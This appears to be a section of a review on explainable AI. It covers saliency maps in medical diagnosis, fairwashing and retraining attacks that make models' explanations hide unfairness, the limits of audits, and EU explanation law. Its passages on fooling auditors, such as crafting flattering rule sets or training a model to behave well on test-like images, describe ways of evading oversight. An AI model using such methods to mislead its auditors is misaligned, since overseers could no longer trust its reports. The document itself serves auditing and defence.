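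Doctors may also not notice what kind of explanation they are looking at. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a 2025 study of software that recognises genetic syndromes from faces, participants saw saliency maps and scores for regions of the face. Their usefulness ratings for the two were strongly correlated, and they used the terms interchangeably. On one image, the map seemed to help. It drew attention to the downward slant of the eyes, a classic sign of Noonan syndrome, and participants who saw it improved more than those who saw only the AI's prediction. But the researchers picked this image because the two groups differed so much on it, so it illustrates a possible benefit but doesn't show how common it is.

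Even a faithful map doesn't show that a diagnosis is right. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports this as one of the critics' main objections. If a classifier wrongly calls a harmless lump malignant, a faithful map will still highlight the lump. A map is more useful as a warning. If it highlights a hospital's label in the corner of the scan, the doctor has a reason to distrust the prediction. A map that highlights the lump is much weaker evidence for the prediction, because many methods trace an object's outline regardless of what the network has learned.

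### Fairwashing

A company under review has a motive to make an unfair model look fair. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) considers a company that fears an audit and looks for a simple explanation model that mostly agrees with its real model but appears fairer.

Their explanations are short lists of if-then rules, and the search minimises

(1 − β) · error + β · unfairness + λK

The error is the share of people for whom the rules and the real model disagree. Unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions, K is the number of rules, and β and λ set the relative weights of these terms. For a model that predicts income, the search found rules that agreed with it on 90.8 per cent of people and had an unfairness of 0.058, compared with the model's 0.13. For a model that predicts reoffending, the rules had an unfairness of 0.080, compared with the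 model's 0.17, but they disagreed with the model on a quarter of people, which an auditor might well notice.

Explaining one decision at a time made the deception easier. For each of 2,634 women who had received the unfavourable prediction from the income model, the search found rules that reproduced that prediction and showed no unfairness among similar people.

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that testing such rules on new people or on an updated model usually fails to expose them. The false explanations agreed with the real model about as often for new people as for the original ones. One built for a neural network matched it on 95 per cent of people and matched three other models on 93 to 95 per cent. They suggest measuring how widely unfairness varies among all explanations that fit the model equally well. A wide range means that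 a company has plenty of room to choose a flattering one.

These experiments left the real model unchanged, but Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues, in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, retrained small networks so that a sensitive feature such as gender got low attributions. On the income data, gradient × input ranked gender among the five most important features for an average of 4,485 people before retraining and about three afterwards. The change carried over to all six methods they tested, including integrated gradients, LIME and a version of SHAP, but they didn't test DeepLIFT. Test accuracy fell by only 2.7 percentage points on average, though about 10 per cent of predictions changed, so retraining affected more than the attributions. It sometimes made the model more unfair, sometimes less, and sometimes made little difference.

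Dimanov and colleagues conclude that a low attribution for a sensitive feature, even a correct one, is not reliable evidence about a model's fairness. In their example, a model ignores gender but still rejects every woman who deserves a good outcome and accepts every man who does, because the women differ in another feature. *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, by Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, shows that people can also deliberately build models for which those two methods give misleading explanations.

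All of these experiments used tables of personal data. The retraining attacks on image classifiers suggest that similar deception is possible with heatmaps, but those attacks moved highlights and didn't hide discrimination against a group of people.

### Are explanations from an opponent worth anything?

Bordt and colleagues argue that a company can influence its explanations without cheating, because it chooses the explanation method, the method's settings, the exact model and the reference data. Each choice can change the explanation while remaining defensible. In one of their examples, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94 per cent of predictions for a diabetes dataset, yet their SHAP explanations differed for a patient to whom both gave the same prediction. With DeepLIFT, a company can choose between Rescale and RevealCancel, between a black and a blurred reference, and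 between maps with and without the class-mean correction. It could compute maps with all of these options and publish the one it likes best.

An examiner who wants to check an explanation of a classifier's decision has to be able to query the model, and someone who can do that can test the decisions directly, without the explanation. For example, suppose an auditor uses DeepLIFT to find out whether a watermark matters, with a copy of the image without the watermark as the reference. Every other pixel equals its reference and gets a score of zero, so the watermark's scores must add up to the difference between the two images' logits. The auditor could have found that difference by running the classifier once on each image.

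Honest explanations can save an auditor work. *XAudit* (2022) studies how many queries an auditor needs to find out whether a model is sensitive to a feature. For linear classifiers, it finds counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change to get a different decision, extremely helpful. The shortest way across a linear boundary is parallel to the model's weights, so a single correct explanation reveals the relative weight of every feature. The auditor can also check part of the explanation with one query, by submitting the changed input. A heatmap of a deep network offers neither advantage.

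Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give a more general answer, which they revised in November 2026. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. Suppose a model outputs "yes" when its score is above 0, and at one input the score is 1 and its slope (the gradient) is 0. If the slope can't change by more than 2 per unit, the score must stay above 0 for any change in the input smaller than 1. Without that limit, the score could drop below 0 at an input arbitrarily close to the first, and the user couldn't tell from the gradient whether it does.

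Gradients are provably uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but they are informative if the function's slopes and curvature are small enough. Similar results hold for SHAP on decision trees. The proofs cover tabular data, and extending them to images remains future work. The results suggest that a company that wants its explanations to be accepted as informative should also supply evidence of how smooth its model is.

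The objection by Bordt and colleagues applies mainly to explanations that the company supplies. They accept that an examiner's own tests may resemble explanation methods. An auditor can still compute maps to find things to test, as a developer can with SpRAy's clusters.

### What European law asks for

Nielsen and colleagues find a right to an explanation in European data protection law, but Bordt and colleagues disputed this in 2022 because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) mentions such a right only in a recital, an introductory passage that isn't binding. Article 15 of the GDPR does entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and Bordt and colleagues expected the EU Court of Justice to settle what that requires.

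In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, a customer couldn't get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that people are entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. Giving them a complex formula is not enough, but telling them how different data would have changed the result may be. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

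The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output. When such an organisation makes a decision that significantly affects someone, Article 86 lets that person ask it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. It generally doesn't cover medical devices, so a patient usually couldn't use it to request an explanation of a tumour classifier's role in a diagnosis.

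Under the 2024 text, both articles apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, and Article 13 applies to products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The duties that bind a company in December 2026 may therefore differ from those in the original timetable.

A heatmap alone would probably satisfy neither the ruling nor the Act. It shows where the attributions lie, but not what principle connects those pixels with the decision or how much the person who made the final decision relied on the system. Finding out how different data would have changed the result requires running the model on different data, and complete attributions can predict such changes poorly. A map might still form part of the documentation under Article 13, along with its reference input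 and known limits.

Someone who wants to challenge a decision needs more than an explanation. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) finds that LIME, counterfactuals and another common method are of limited use for this. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the example of an applicant who learns that her credit history is "insufficient". She can't check whether that is accurate or whether similar applicants were treated the same way. She would also need access to evidence, somewhere to bring the challenge, clear standards and an effective remedy.

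### What an auditor can add

How much an auditor can check depends most on access to the model. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers auditors who see only predictions and explanations for a random sample of inputs. The paper treats an explanation as a simple model that should match the real one within a small region, so checking it takes several inputs from the same region. If a region contains one in a million images, an auditor needs about a million random images to expect one in it. When inputs have many features, regions often contain a far smaller share. The result covers gradient explanations but not Shapley values, which don't define a region. DeepLIFT maps don't define one either, so an auditor would first have to decide what a map should predict.

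An auditor who has the model's weights can compute maps with trusted software and a reference of their own choice, and access to the training data lets them look for cues such as the red patch. Neither kind of access protects against a model that someone has retrained to give false maps, because trusted software will reproduce them. The auditor also has to confirm that the company handed over the model it uses.

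A deletion test that compares a map's pixel ranking with a random order can detect some manipulated maps, as it did for one of the networks that Heo and colleagues manipulated. It won't detect a false map that still highlights a few important pixels. The images with deleted pixels may also be unlike those the model was trained on, which could distort the test's results.

Comparing several methods and references makes it harder for a company to mislead an auditor with one flattering map. If the maps disagree, Sarpong and Commey advise checking that they explain the same output at the same level of detail, then comparing their references, and then measuring each method's approximation error. Only disagreement that remains after these checks should be called substantive. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since the retraining by Dimanov and colleagues affected six methods at once.

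Auditors can use behavioural tests to answer narrower questions more directly than with a map. For example, they can paste a watermark onto other photographs to check whether the classifier relies on it, or compare error rates for different groups of people on independently collected images. These tests find only the problems someone thought to look for. A dishonest company could also train its model to behave well on images that look like test images, so any alterations should look as natural as possible.

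Cryptography can help when a company won't reveal its weights. The company first publishes a commitment, which fixes the model without revealing it. It can then prove that a given map came from running a stated program on that model and a given image. This rules out invented maps, but the bank's manipulated loan model would still pass, because its misleading DeepLIFT scores are what the method computes. Proofs for large networks can also take a lot of computation.

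The cheapest addition is better reporting. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for anyone who publishes attributions:

1. The model, its training, and the output explained, such as a logit or a probability.
2. What counts as a feature, and how the display treats signs, scaling and smoothing.
3. The reference or set of references.
4. What it means for a feature to be absent.
5. The path or sampling scheme.
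6. Which axioms the method satisfies.
7. The approximation error and any randomness.
8. The result of a test with random weights or shuffled labels.
9. One measure of faithfulness and one of stability.
10. The known failures that could apply.

Sarpong and Commey's example report, for integrated gradients with a blurred reference on an image classifier, fits in one paragraph. A report on DeepLIFT would also need to state whether the software used the Rescale or RevealCancel rule, and which operations it handled with plain gradients. Sarpong and Commey count the rule for passing scores back through the network among the choices that define a method, but none of their ten reporting items explicitly covers it.

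Sarpong and Commey propose the checklist for researchers and reviewers and do not present it as an agreed standard. A company could complete every item truthfully for a manipulated model, and the checklist does not cover how the company selected the images.
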